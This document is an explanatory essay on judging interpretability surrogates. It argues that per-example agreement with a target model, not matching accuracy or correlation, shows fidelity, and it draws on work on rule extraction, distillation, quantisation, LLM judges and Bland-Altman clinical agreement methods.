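# Validating interpretability surrogates: per-example agreement versus matching accuracy

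## What is an interpretability surrogate, and what must it get right?

An interpretability surrogate is a model that people study in place of the model they want to understand or oversee, which is called the target. They usually do this because the surrogate is simpler or because they can look inside it. For example, a bank might score loan applications with a large neural network and fit a short decision tree to the network's decisions, so that an auditor can read the tree and draw conclusions about the network.

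People use surrogates because most modern models are hard to interpret directly. A neural network's behaviour depends on thousands to billions of numerical weights, few of which mean anything on their own, and companies that sell access to a model often show outsiders only its outputs. What people learn from a surrogate applies to the target only if the two are similar in the respect that matters. Aggregate matching checks this by comparing average scores. The surrogate passes if both models get 90% of a test right, or if their scores rise and fall together across tests. Another check compares the two models input by input and counts how often they give the same output, which can be rare even when their average scores match.

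### The main kinds of surrogate

Decision trees and rule lists extracted from a trained model are among the oldest kinds of surrogate. Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, from the mid-1990s, presented TREPAN, an algorithm that builds a tree by querying a trained network. TREPAN labels the training examples with the network's classifications, right or wrong, and generates more inputs for the network to classify where there are too few real examples. To choose which node to expand next, it multiplies the share of inputs that reach each node by the share of those inputs on which the tree and network disagree, and picks the node with the largest product. For a network that diagnosed heart disease from 13 features, the resulting trees had about 12 decision points.

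Such a tree covers every possible input, while a local linear approximation covers only inputs close to a given one. The best-known method, LIME, makes many small changes to an input, records the target's output for each, and fits a weighted sum of the features to those outputs. For one rejected loan application, the fitted sum might show that, among similar applicants, higher income raises the score a little and a late payment lowers it a lot.

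Other surrogates are themselves neural networks. A distilled student is a smaller network that developers train on the target's outputs, such as a language model that fits on a phone and is trained to reproduce a large model's answers. A circuit is a subset of the target's own components that researchers claim is enough to produce some behaviour, such as completing "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to" with "Mary". It might contain a few dozen components. A replacement model is a copy of the target in which researchers have swapped some components for more interpretable approximations, such as a layer in which only a few units are active at a time and each tends to respond to one recognisable topic.

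Sometimes the surrogate is a different, open model. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) asked in *Surrogate Fidelity* when open Llama and Qwen models can stand in for GPT and Gemini models, whose interfaces reveal at most the probabilities of a few likely next words. Nobody built these surrogates to imitate their targets, so any resemblance has to come from similar training.

Language models can now write surrogates too. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a tool that returned only a stroke model's predictions and asked for a formula that reproduced them. The formulas followed their targets more closely than an analyst's did, but they had a median of 128 terms, compared with the analyst's 42. Greater faithfulness usually requires greater complexity. *Context-Adaptive Inference*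 (2026) describes the design problem as a trade-off between faithfulness and a penalty for complexity, and a formula with 128 terms is already hard to read.

### Three questions about one surrogate

Suppose a filter decides which requests a chatbot should refuse. It receives ten requests, and the first five are harmful. The chatbot should refuse those five and answer the rest. The target gets two wrong, and so do both surrogates below.

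| Request | Correct answer | Target | Surrogate A | Surrogate B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | refuse | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| 4 | refuse | refuse | answer | refuse |
| 5 | refuse | answer | refuse | answer |
| 6 | answer | refuse | answer | refuse |
| 7 | answer | answer | refuse | answer |
| 8–10 | answer | answer | answer | answer |

Accuracy is the share of inputs on which a model gives the correct answer. All three models here score 80%, so comparing their accuracy cannot distinguish the surrogates from each other.

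Per-example agreement is the share of inputs on which the surrogate and the target give the same output, whether that output is right or wrong. Surrogate B agrees with the target on all ten requests, and surrogate A agrees on six. The inputs on which a surrogate's output differs from the target's are its discordant cases, which for A are requests 4 to 7.

B can give the same outputs as the target for different reasons. Suppose the target refuses any request containing the word "poison", B refuses any request containing "how much", and all five refused requests contain both. If request 6 is reworded from "how much of this plant would poison a cat" to "how much of this plant would harm a cat", the target answers and B still refuses. The original ten outputs could not have revealed this difference, so finding it required changing an input and comparing how each model responded.

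Fidelity is the general term for how closely a surrogate reproduces its target. The term is of little use unless a writer specifies which of the last two questions it refers to and names the measure.

### Fidelity and accuracy in the rule-extraction literature

Researchers who extracted rules from neural networks in the 1990s already distinguished fidelity from accuracy. *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules from trained artificial neural networks* (Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, 1995) proposed judging extracted rules by fidelity, accuracy, consistency and comprehensibility. Craven and Shavlik defined accuracy as the percentage of test examples that an extracted tree classifies correctly, and fidelity as per-example agreement, the percentage of test examples on which the tree agrees with the network.

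They reported both numbers for four two-class tasks, so we can calculate the share of examples that both models got wrong, which they did not report. When two models disagree in a two-class task, exactly one is wrong, so this share is the sum of the two error rates minus the disagreement rate, all divided by two. The last column below shows this share as a fraction of the network's error rate.

| Task | Network accuracy | Tree accuracy | Agreement | Network's errors that the tree repeats (derived) |
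|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 94.1% | about 90% |
| Promoters (a type of DNA sequence) | 90.6% | 87.6% | 85.7% | about 40% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 91.4% | 92.4% | about 58% |
| Party affiliation from votes | 92.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | about 83% |

In the first three tasks, the tree is about three points less accurate than the network, so these surrogates look about equally good if we compare only accuracy. But the heart-disease tree repeats nine in ten of its network's mistakes, while the promoter tree repeats only about four in ten. Someone who studied the promoter tree to learn where its network goes wrong would miss most of the network's mistakes. Craven and Shavlik described all four trees as close approximations, which seems generous for the promoter tree.

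The two goals can also conflict. Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, imagined adding one test example that the network gets wrong. If the extracted rules copy the network's answer, they lose accuracy, and if they give the correct answer, they lose fidelity. Zhou concluded that researchers had been confusing two projects. They should pursue accuracy and ignore fidelity if they want a readable model to replace the network, and do the opposite if they want to understand it. For understanding, a surrogate more accurate than its target is a bad sign, because it has left out some of the target's errors. Bewley, in *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box*, agrees and sees no coherent compromise between the two.

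A large difference in accuracy between a surrogate and the original model can rule the surrogate out, because two models whose accuracies differ by ten percentage points must disagree on at least a tenth of the inputs. A small difference doesn't show that the surrogate is faithful, since the two models may make errors on different inputs.

High fidelity does not guarantee accuracy either. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a network to predict medical insurance costs, then fitted a linear surrogate to the network's predictions. Fidelity and accuracy were both measured with R², which is 1 for a perfect fit and 0 for a model that always predicts the average. The surrogate scored 0.92 against the network's predictions but only 0.67 against the true costs. On the true costs, the network scored 0.87 and a linear model trained directly on the data scored 0.78. The surrogate therefore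 captured most of the network's behaviour but none of its accuracy advantage over the directly trained linear model.

An accurate description of what a model computes can still be a poor guide to medicine. Liu and Yang deliberately scored the surrogates without any patient outcomes and tested claims about patients separately. The surrogates scored very well, but of 601 unexpected relationships that GPT-6 Astra read out of the unaltered models, only 11% held in patients from a later period, compared with 6% for randomly chosen pairs of variables.

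### What researchers report as fidelity today

"Fidelity" has since come to mean more than matching labels. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 362 papers that propose ways to evaluate explanations and sorted the measures into 41 groups. Twenty-one groups relate at least partly to fidelity, and the review found no accepted way to quantify it. Its definition, that an explanation should reflect the model's true reasoning, concerns the third question above, while Craven and Shavlik's concerns the second. Two papers that both report a fidelity of 0.95 may therefore have measured different properties.

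| Measure | What it compares | Paired by input? |
|---|---|---|
| Label match | Surrogate's and target's chosen answers | Yes |
| Mean absolute or root mean squared error | Size of the gap between their numerical outputs | Yes |
| R² | Squared gap, relative to how much the target's output varies | Yes |
| Correlation | Whether their outputs rise and fall together across inputs | Yes |
| Divergence between output distributions | Probabilities they assign to every possible output | Yes |
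| Difference in accuracy | Two averages | No |
| Recovered performance | Share of the target's average score that a circuit or replacement model restores, relative to a damaged baseline | No, unless computed per prompt |

*Evaluating Explainability in Machine Learning Predictions through Explainer-Agnostic Metrics* (Munoz, da Costa and colleagues, 2023) defines both an unpaired and a paired measure. The unpaired measure, "performance degradation", is the difference between the model's and the surrogate's accuracies divided by their mean. The paired measure, "surrogate fidelity", is the fraction of examples on which the two give the same label. In the filter example, surrogate A has a degradation of zero, a perfect score, but a fidelity of 0.6.

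Claims about single inputs require paired measures, but these have limitations too. R² depends on how widely the target's outputs vary, so the same error gives a higher R² when they vary more. It helps to also report the error in the output's own units, as Liu and Yang did. Their surrogates had a mean R² of 0.976 and were off by an average of 0.126 in log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio between the probability that an event happens and the probability that it doesn't), or about three percentage points when the risk is near 50%.

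Correlation is a weaker test than R² because it ignores constant offsets. If a surrogate's log-odds were always 2 higher than the target's, the correlation would be perfect, yet the surrogate would give the opposite answer wherever the target's log-odds lay between −2 and 0. Chlenski and colleagues chose squared correlation because they want to know whether one model's outputs predict another's after simple rescaling. They also found that it can be high partly because both models are accurate. On yes/no reading questions, the squared correlation between Llama 3-8B and GPT-4o was 0.66 over all questions, but 0.42 and 0.35 within the two groups of questions that share a correct answer. Much of the overall figure came from both models telling the "yes" questions from the "no" questions.

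Local surrogates are mostly compared with the model on synthetic inputs. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) computes R² on perturbed copies of one input, *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) computes root mean squared error on 50,000 synthetic points around it, and *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE* (2026) applies weighted versions of such measures to text and image generators. A good score shows that the approximation holds nearby, provided the synthetic neighbours resemble real ones. In *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, Craven (1996) insisted on real test examples so that fidelity would reflect how often each kind of input occurs. He also required examples that the extraction algorithm had never seen, so that the estimate would be unbiased.

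### Claims about a population and claims about a case

What a surrogate must get right depends on the claim it is used to support. "The target errs on 5% of requests" is a claim about a population, so a surrogate with the same error rate on that population gives the right number even if it errs on entirely different requests. But confirming that the rates match requires running the target on a labelled sample, which already yields the target's error rate. The surrogate is therefore useful for this claim only on a new population where nobody has run the target, and where the match has to be assumed.

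To support a claim about a single case, such as "the target refused this request because it mentions poison", a surrogate must refuse the same request for the same reason. Surrogate A does not refuse two of the five requests that the target refused, so it has no refusal to explain in those cases. It also refuses two requests that the target answered, and an analyst could explain either refusal sensibly without describing anything the target did. When the target is available, its output on a single request is easy to check. Its reason is harder to check, and high average agreement is little evidence that the surrogate shares it.

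Many claims in auditing fall between these two. One fault that Liu and Yang planted in their clinical models set the risk estimate too low for a subgroup of 6% to 13% of patients. To support a claim about such a subgroup, a surrogate has to track the target within it, and an average over all patients can hide a failure to do so.

Even the population claim is harder to establish for agents, which act repeatedly in an environment. Bewley points out that two agents can earn the same average reward while behaving very differently, so equal reward is not evidence of fidelity. Nor does closely matching a target's actions guarantee similar performance. In one driving experiment Bewley describes, the largest decision trees imitated driving policies with more than 99.9% accuracy on unseen test data, yet medium-sized trees were about twice as good at avoiding crashes. An agent's actions determine which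 situations it meets next, so small differences can lead a surrogate into situations its target never encounters.

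## Can two models score the same and still disagree case by case?

Two models can have the same accuracy and still disagree on many inputs, because accuracy depends on how many errors a model makes, not on which inputs it gets wrong. If each model gets 10% of inputs wrong and they never err on the same input, they disagree on 20% of inputs. Simple algebra gives the limits on disagreement for any pair of accuracies.

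### How much agreement two accuracies allow

Suppose every input has two possible outputs, such as "refuse" and "answer". Let a be the target's accuracy, b the surrogate's accuracy, and x the share of inputs that both models get right. These three numbers determine the share that only the target gets right, the share that only the surrogate gets right, and the share that both get wrong.

| | Surrogate right | Surrogate wrong | Total |
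|---|---|---|---|
| Target right | x | a − x | a |
| Target wrong | b − x | 1 − a − b + x | 1 − a |
| Total | b | 1 − b | 1 |

Suppose two models have accuracies a and b, and both are right on a fraction x of the examples. Both are then wrong on a fraction 1 − a − b + x. If there are only two possible outputs, the models give the same output whenever both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement is x + (1 − a − b + x), or 1 − a − b + 2x.

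The accuracies alone don't determine x, but they do limit it. x can be no larger than the smaller of a and b, so agreement is at most 1 − |a − b|. None of the four shares can be negative, so x must also be at least a + b − 1 or 0, whichever is larger. Agreement is therefore at least |a + b − 1|.

Independent errors give a useful reference point between these limits. The surrogate is then as likely to be wrong on inputs the target gets wrong as on any others, so x equals ab and agreement is ab + (1 − a)(1 − b).

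| Target accuracy | Surrogate accuracy | Lowest agreement | Agreement if errors are independent | Highest agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 20% | 52% | 100% |
| 80% | 80% | 60% | 68% | 100% |
| 90% | 90% | 80% | 82% | 100% |
| 90% | 80% | 70% | 74% | 90% |
| 99% | 99% | 98% | 98% | 100% |

The two surrogates in the filter example lie at opposite ends of the 80% row, A at 60% and B at 100%.

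The range of possible agreement narrows as accuracy rises. Any two models that are 99% accurate on an easy test agree on at least 98% of its inputs, so that level of agreement is no evidence that they are similar in anything but accuracy. Agreement is easier to interpret when converted into the share of the target's errors that the surrogate repeats. For two models at 90% accuracy, 82% agreement means the surrogate repeats one in ten of the target's errors, and 90% agreement means it repeats half of them.

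If there are more than two possible outputs, two models can both be wrong on the same example and still disagree. The highest possible agreement is the same as with two outputs, but the lowest falls to zero whenever the models' accuracies, a and b, add up to less than 1. For example, two models that each get 40% of a four-option test right could disagree on every question.

### Compressed copies with unchanged accuracy

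Compression is a good place to look for hidden disagreement because the surrogate is made from the target model itself. Engineers often quantise a model, storing its weights with fewer bits so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Researchers who study the quantised copy and draw conclusions about the original are using the copy as a surrogate.

*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) found that when quantisation changes a language model's answers, about as many go from wrong to right as from right to wrong. The change in accuracy is the difference between these two numbers, while the number of changed answers is at least their sum, so accuracy can stay level even when many answers change. Gains can match losses even though a good model has more right answers to lose, because models tend to choose their right answers by a wider margin, and quantisation changed wrong answers at least twice as often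 as right ones. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) cites related evidence that quantisation does the most damage on inputs where the original model's confidence was already low.

*One Checkpoint, Four Converters* (2026) tested 8-bit versions of vision models and found that conversions that kept accuracy within one percentage point still changed between 2.4% and 4.1% of decisions. The conversion software uses a sample of 256 calibration images to choose how to round. Repeating a conversion with a different sample produced copies that disagreed with each other about as often. So some of the disagreement comes from arbitrary choices in making the copy, and a different sample would have changed which inputs were affected.

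*The Illusion of Equivalency* (Rababah, Qamar and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger changes. On Winogrande, a two-option test, the language model Vicuna-7B and its 6-bit copy both scored 52%, but both were right on only 29.4% of questions. From the table above, each was right on another 22.6% where the other was wrong, so they agreed on 54.8%. Two models with these scores and independent errors would have agreed on 50.1%.

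This example shows equal accuracy with almost no agreement beyond chance, but it is weak evidence about quantisation. A score of 52% on a two-option test is close to guessing, so small changes to the model can easily change its answers. The originals and copies may also have differed in something besides rounding. On ARC, a set of school science questions, Vicuna's accuracy rose from 59.4% to 69.9% at 8 bits, while Llama-3.2-3B's fell from 74.1% to 62.8%. Both changed little between 8 and 4 bits. Rounding to 8 bits usually has little effect, so differences in the software or the scoring may explain much of the disagreement.

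Rababah and colleagues report "correctness agreement", the share of inputs that both models get right. This differs from per-example agreement because it doesn't count inputs where both models give the same wrong answer, so even a perfect copy of a model with 52% accuracy would score only 0.52. They take a correctness agreement of 0.682 for Mistral-7B on ARC to mean that 31.8% of decisions flipped. But the original scored 80.8% and the copy 71.0%, so both were wrong on 16.4% of questions, and only 15.4% changed between right and wrong. The two models may have chosen different wrong options on some of the questions they both missed, so the share of changed answers is between 15.4% and 31.8%.

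### When accuracies rise and fall together

A surrogate's accuracy can also rise and fall with the target's across many tasks, often with a very high correlation. This seems like stronger evidence than one matching score. One example has four equally large tasks with two possible outputs per input.

| Task | Target accuracy | Surrogate accuracy | Agreement if errors are independent |
|---|---|---|---|
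| 1 | 60% | 58% | 51.6% |
| 2 | 70% | 69% | 57.6% |
| 3 | 80% | 81% | 68.6% |
| 4 | 90% | 89% | 81.2% |

The two columns of accuracies have a correlation of about 0.997. If the two models' errors are independent within each task, the models agree on about 65% of inputs overall, and the surrogate repeats only 31% of the target's errors. Overall agreement could be anywhere from 49% to 99% with the same accuracies, and so the same correlation.

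The correlation is high because the tasks differ in difficulty. Task 1 is hard for both models and task 4 is easy for both, and that alone makes the scores rise together. Most competent models would show the same pattern, including ones unrelated to the target.

The correlation depends on the choice of tasks. Suppose the target had scored 79, 80, 81 and 82 and the surrogate had missed by the same amounts as before, scoring 77, 79, 82 and 81. The correlation drops to 0.87, while agreement under independent errors rises slightly, to 68%. The surrogate is no worse a copy than before, but the tasks are now about equally hard, so difficulty contributes much less to the correlation. A researcher could raise the correlation again by adding one very easy task and one very hard one.

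### Accurate rankings from judges that disagree with people

Research on automatic judging provides real data on the same problem. Developers often use a language model instead of a human rater to judge which of two chatbot responses is better. They can check the model's individual verdicts, or average its verdicts for each chatbot and check the resulting ranking. The ranking is the aggregate measure, and differences in quality between chatbots correspond to the differences in task difficulty above.

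In *JuStRank*, Gera, Boni and colleagues (2024) ranked 63 systems using 48 judges and compared the results with a ranking from human votes. They used Kendall's tau, the share of pairs of systems that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The best judge had a tau of 0.83. Judges that did better on individual verdicts did not always rank systems better. Gera and colleagues explain that a ranking depends on how a judge's errors are spread across systems as well as on how many there are.

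The same rate of agreement with people can produce opposite rankings, depending on where the disagreements fall. Suppose people prefer chatbot X to chatbot Y in 70% of comparisons, and a judge agrees with them on 65% and disagrees on 35%. If the disagreements are spread evenly across the comparisons, the judge picks X in 56% of them, and X still comes out ahead after a few hundred verdicts. If the disagreements all fall on comparisons that X won, the judge picks X in only 35%, and Y comes out ahead.

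In a preregistered study by Han and Kim (2026), *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, two judge models ranked systems almost as human voters did but often disagreed with individual votes. The study had five judge models re-judge 4,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between two responses, and then ranked nine systems by the votes and by each judge's verdicts. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each had a Kendall's tau of 0.89 with the voters' ranking, meaning they reversed only about two of the 36 pairs of systems. Their agreement with individual votes was low, with a Cohen's kappa (where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect) of 0.27 and 0.30. GPT-6 Luna had a kappa of 0.05 and a tau of only 0.17, and it favoured Anthropic's systems much more than the voters did.

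Low agreement on single cases doesn't guarantee an accurate ranking. Han and Kim had predicted a median tau above 0.8 but found 0.67. A good ranking also reveals little about the underlying errors. With nine systems, every judge's tau was within the range that randomly placed errors would produce, so it was impossible to tell from the ranking alone whether the errors were random or systematic.

The votes are an imperfect standard, since each comes from one user, who may have had unusual taste or clicked carelessly. This may partly explain why the three cheapest judges all disagreed with the vote on 15.8% of the comparisons where each picked a winner, when independent disagreements would have given 3.5%. Han and Kim could not tell how much of the excess came from shared bias and how much from odd votes. Errors tend to overlap even between models that nobody built to imitate each other, because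 some inputs are hard for most models and some have bad labels. So if a surrogate agrees with its model more often than it would if their errors were independent, that is weak evidence that it copies the model.

As the four-task example suggests, these correlations also depend on how much the systems differ in quality. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference*, found that automatic rankings could correlate above 0.90 with human ones, but that the match got much worse when they considered only systems of similar quality. They excluded pairs that the human ratings could not separate, so uncertainty in those ratings is unlikely to be the whole explanation. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) similarly warns that researchers evaluating search systems can inflate a correlation just by including more systems of varied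 quality.

Checking agreement on individual items can also change which judges pass. In *Judge's Verdict* (2025), 36 of 54 judges had a correlation with human scores of at least 0.80, but only 27 reached the top tier once the test included kappa.

### Students that fail to copy their teachers

A distilled student should be more likely to match its target than a judge or an unrelated model, since developers train it to reproduce the target's outputs. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues ran the best-known test of this in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021). They trained students only on the outputs of a target, or "teacher", without the correct labels, and measured how often student and teacher chose the same label for new inputs.

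Copying worked on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Stanton and colleagues trained a small teacher network on only 200 images, which gave it about 85% accuracy, and then trained an identical student network on the teacher's outputs for a much larger set. With enough images, the two agreed on over 99% of test images. Teachers trained on all the data would have been over 99% accurate, and any two networks that accurate agree on at least 98% of images, so high agreement would have been weak evidence of copying. Because this teacher got about 15% of images wrong, the agreement shows that the student reproduced more than nine in ten of its errors.

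Copying was much less successful on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. Stanton and colleagues used the same 56-layer architecture, ResNet-56, for both the teacher and the student. Even after they added 50,000 synthetic images to the training set, the two networks agreed on fewer than 80% of test images.

With less training data, the student was more accurate than its teacher, so it must have disagreed with the teacher on some examples. As the training set grew, the student agreed with the teacher more often, and its accuracy fell towards the teacher's. A developer who chose the most accurate of these students would have picked the one that agreed least with the teacher.

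The conflict mostly disappears if the teacher is much better than the student could become alone. When Stanton and colleagues used an ensemble as the teacher, averaging the outputs of several networks, closer copying tended to improve the student a little. But the best agreement they reached with a five-network ensemble on CIFAR-100 was only 86%.

The same problem occurred with text. On IMDB, where the task is to classify film reviews as positive or negative, a teacher with 79.4% accuracy and a student with 80.4% agreed on 86.5% of reviews. There are only two labels, so the formulas above apply directly. Independent errors would have given 68% agreement, and perfect overlap 99%. The student repeated about 65% of the teacher's errors, which can't be inferred from the one-point difference in accuracy. Whether that much overlap is good enough depends on the use.

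#### Why the students failed

Most of the students had the same architecture as their teacher, and doubling a student's depth raised agreement by only two or three points, so the disagreement probably didn't arise because the students were too small. Stanton and colleagues examined two other explanations.

One possible explanation was identifiability, meaning that many different students might match the teacher on the training inputs but differ elsewhere. If so, more or better inputs would help. Stanton and colleagues tried rotated, recoloured, blended and synthetic images, and in another experiment they trained students on images the teacher had never seen. Some of these changes raised agreement slightly, but never far beyond 85%.

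The other explanation was that optimisation fails to find a faithful student even though one exists. The evidence for this was stronger, since many students didn't match their teacher even on the inputs they were trained on. With a smaller network, ResNet-20, agreement on the training images was 79% after the usual 300 passes through the data and 83% after 5,000.

A student with the teacher's own weights would have been a perfect copy, so a faithful ResNet-20 student was possible. Stanton and colleagues therefore started some students part of the way from random weights to the teacher's final weights. Students that started a quarter of the way there still ended up at a different and worse solution, while those that started three-eighths of the way reached nearly 100% agreement with the teacher. Researchers can't use this method to build a simpler surrogate, because it has no matching weights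 to start from. But the result shows that a suitable architecture and training on the target's outputs are not enough to make a surrogate faithful, so researchers have to measure the agreement.

#### A control for shared competence

Even high agreement doesn't show that one model has copied another. Stanton and colleagues imagine three unrelated models with accuracies of 55%, 75% and 95%. The 55% model can agree with the 95% model on at most 60% of inputs, while the 75% model must agree with it on at least 70%. The 75% model therefore looks like the better copy only because it is more accurate.

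As a control, they trained a second teacher independently, distilled a student from it by the same procedure, and measured how often this student agreed with the first teacher, which it had never imitated. If it agrees with the first teacher as often as that teacher's own student does, the agreement comes from general competence. Only a higher rate of agreement from the teacher's own student is evidence of copying. On CIFAR-100, the independent students often agreed with the teacher nearly as much as its own students did.

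I think this control deserves much wider use in interpretability, including outside distillation. Someone who extracts a decision tree from a network could train a second network on the same data, extract a tree from that, and compare both trees with the first network. If both trees match it equally well, the first tree may describe the task more than it describes the network. The main obstacle is that few people can train a second large language model. A surrogate built from an existing model of similar accuracy would be a rougher substitute, because that model may also differ from the target in its training data and design.

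### Agreement and improvement in language models

The networks in those experiments were small by current standards. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) tested distillation with Qwen and Llama language models, with students of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Distillation improved the smallest students' average accuracy by about ten points on some groups of tasks. But students that agreed more with their teachers did not reliably perform better. Across eight tests of common sense, rank correlations between agreement and student performance ranged from −0.32 to 0.21, and none was statistically significant. Across six sets of maths problems, all the correlations were negative, and two were significant (−0.63 for MultiArith and −0.37 for SVAMP).

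Ramesh and colleagues suggest that effective students depart from their teachers' outputs. I doubt the correlations support this. They seem to use "student performance" to mean the improvement from distillation, because they report that it falls as students get larger, while accuracy rises. Larger students start out closer to the teacher's accuracy, so they have less to gain, and their higher accuracy also means they must agree with the teacher more.

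The MultiArith results show how strong this effect can be. The largest teacher scored 96.2%. With one distillation method, the 0.5-billion-parameter student improved from 76.2% to 86.2%, so it could agree with the teacher on at most 90% of problems. The 7-billion-parameter student went from 96.8% to 97.2%, so it had to agree on at least 93%. The small student gained far more accuracy but was bound to agree less, however faithfully either student copied the teacher. For this reason alone, we should expect a negative correlation between accuracy gain and agreement across students of different sizes.

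The improvement in agreement after distillation is also hard to interpret. For the smallest Qwen student and the largest teacher, agreement on MultiArith rose from 73.7% with ordinary fine-tuning to 84.7% with distillation. But accuracy rose by 10 to 15 points, depending on the method, and two models usually agree more when both get more answers right. The student may have learned to copy the teacher or just become better at arithmetic. An independent-teacher control could separate these possibilities.

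### What R² averages away

R² compares numerical outputs input by input, but it averages over the inputs, so a surrogate can have a high R² and still lose whatever made the target worth studying.

Eshbaugh's insurance surrogate shows how this happens. Its R² of 0.92 means it missed 8% of the variance in the network's outputs. The network itself beat a linear model trained directly on the data by only nine points of R² on the true costs. The two figures are fractions of different variances, so the comparison is rough, but the missing part was about large enough to contain everything useful that the network had learned beyond a linear relationship.

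More surprisingly, the surrogate predicted the true costs worse than the directly trained linear model did. If the network had learned the true average cost for every kind of customer, the best linear fit to its predictions would also have been the best linear fit to the costs. The shortfall suggests that the surrogate reproduced some of the network's systematic errors but lost its advantages, though chance differences between the training and test data may have contributed.

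R² can also vary between groups of inputs. Eshbaugh trained another network on California house prices, using only areas in the middle 80% by income, and fitted a linear surrogate to it. The surrogate's R² against the network was about 0.65 for middle-income areas and about the same for the richest tenth, but only 0.29 for the poorest tenth. Eshbaugh concludes that the network behaves less linearly in poor areas. That may be right, but R² would also be lower there if the network's predictions varied less.

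Middle-income and rich areas also differed in a way that their equal R² values didn't show. The surrogate predicted prices worse than the network in middle-income areas but better in rich ones, where the network had become much less accurate.

Small groups have very little effect on the overall figure. Suppose a surrogate matches the target perfectly for 94% of patients and is off by half a standard deviation of the target's outputs for each of the other 6%. Its R² is still 0.985, which would look excellent in most papers, even though the surrogate seriously misrepresents the target's outputs for that 6%.

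Reproducing a model's decisions also takes a higher R² than one might expect. Suppose the outputs of a target and a least-squares surrogate follow a joint bell curve, and each model's decision depends on whether its output is above the mean. With an R² of 0.92, the two models make opposite decisions on about 9% of inputs. With an R² of 0.65, they disagree on about 20%. The disagreements cluster near the threshold, where a small numerical error can change the decision.

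## How do clinical researchers decide that one instrument can replace another?

For decades, medical researchers have decided whether a new instrument can replace an old one by measuring the same patients with both and checking whether the results are close enough. They compare the instruments with each other because nobody knows the patient's true value. Doctors often can't measure a quantity directly without harming the patient, so they use indirect methods, and engineers keep developing new ones that are cheaper or less unpleasant.

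For a long time, clinical researchers usually decided this with a correlation coefficient. The statisticians Martin Bland and Douglas Altman argued against the practice in a 1983 paper for other statisticians, but medical researchers "just carried on correlating", as the two later recalled in *Agreed Statistics* (Bland and Altman, 2012). So Bland and Altman wrote a version for doctors, *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement* (Bland and Altman, 1986), which became the most cited article ever to appear in the *Lancet*.

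Their interest began with a study of two methods for measuring how much blood the heart pumps per beat. The methods' results correlated across patients. But the researchers also measured each of 20 patients repeatedly, found a significant correlation within only one, and concluded that the methods disagreed. Bland realised that if a patient's true value stays constant, repeated measurements vary only because of error, and there is no reason to expect the two methods' errors to correlate. One significant result in 20 is what we would expect by chance, however well the methods agreed.

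### What correlation leaves out

When two methods have a correlation of 1, the points on a graph of one against the other could lie on any rising straight line. The methods agree only if the points lie on the line where both readings are equal. Bland and Altman give the example of skinfold callipers, which measure two thicknesses of fat. Halving every reading gives numbers that correlate perfectly with the originals, but a doctor couldn't use the two sets interchangeably.

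Correlation also ignores constant differences. In *Applying the Right Statistics*, Bland and Altman (2003) discuss an X-ray method and a photon-based method of measuring bone density. Their results had a correlation of 0.98, although one method tended to read 0.02 g/cm² higher. A correlation would also have missed the average difference of about 25% between ultrasound and magnetic resonance measurements of kidney volume.

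A subtler problem is that correlation depends on how much the patients differ from one another. Bland and Altman simulated 100 true values and added random error to each to create two measurements. The correlation between the measurements was 0.86 overall, but 0.60 among subjects with true values of 10 or less and 0.62 among the rest. The errors were no larger within each half, but the true values varied less. The same effect explains the correlation of 0.997 in the four-task example.

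Researchers usually test a new instrument on the full range of patients, so a high correlation is almost guaranteed. Statistical significance adds little, because it would be surprising if two instruments designed to measure the same thing were unrelated.

It's also hard to say what counts as a high correlation. One study found a correlation of 0.992 between two meters that measure how fast a person can breathe out. When the researchers connected the meters so that both measured the same breath, the correlation rose to 0.996, which they called a "material improvement". In another study, two methods of estimating babies' gestational age had a correlation of 0.85, but when one method gave 35 weeks, the other gave anywhere from 34 to 39.5 weeks.

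### Limits of agreement, step by step

Bland and Altman proposed examining the differences between paired measurements. As an example, Bland measured the peak breathing-out speed of 17 colleagues and relatives, using a large meter and a small one twice each, in random order. Bland and Altman compared the first reading from each meter, and warned that such a sample gives no evidence about these types of meter in general.

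Researchers first subtract one instrument's reading from the other's for each person and plot the difference against the average of the two readings. The plot shows whether the differences get larger, or more scattered, as the measured quantity increases. If they don't, the mean and standard deviation of the differences summarise them. The mean is the bias, which researchers can correct by subtracting it from one instrument's readings. The standard deviation describes how much the differences vary from person to person.

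The limits of agreement are the mean difference plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations. If the differences roughly follow a bell curve, about 95% of them fall within this range. The table gives the results for the two meters in litres per minute, with the average readings calculated from the published data. Bland and Altman rounded 1.96 to 2.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Average reading, large and small meter | 450 and 452 |
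| Correlation | 0.94 |
| Mean difference, large minus small | −2.1 |
| Standard deviation of the differences | 38.8 |
| Limits of agreement | −80 to 76 |
| Largest difference for one person | 81 (readings of 178 and 259) |

The meters would pass both forms of aggregate matching, since their averages are almost equal and their readings rise and fall together. But the large meter could read 80 below the small one for one person and 76 above it for another, and Bland and Altman judged differences of this size unacceptable for clinical use.

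The limits of agreement are estimates. With only 17 people, the 95% confidence interval was −114 to −45 for the lower limit and 41 to 110 for the upper. Even the narrowest range these intervals allow, −45 to 41, was too wide for one instrument to replace the other. Bland and Altman regret that researchers often leave these intervals out.

If the differences grow in proportion to the quantity, researchers can take logarithms first, which turns the limits into ratios. When researchers compared two ultrasound measurements of how fast heart muscle shortens, one was between 0.80 and 1.27 times the other in about 95% of cases.

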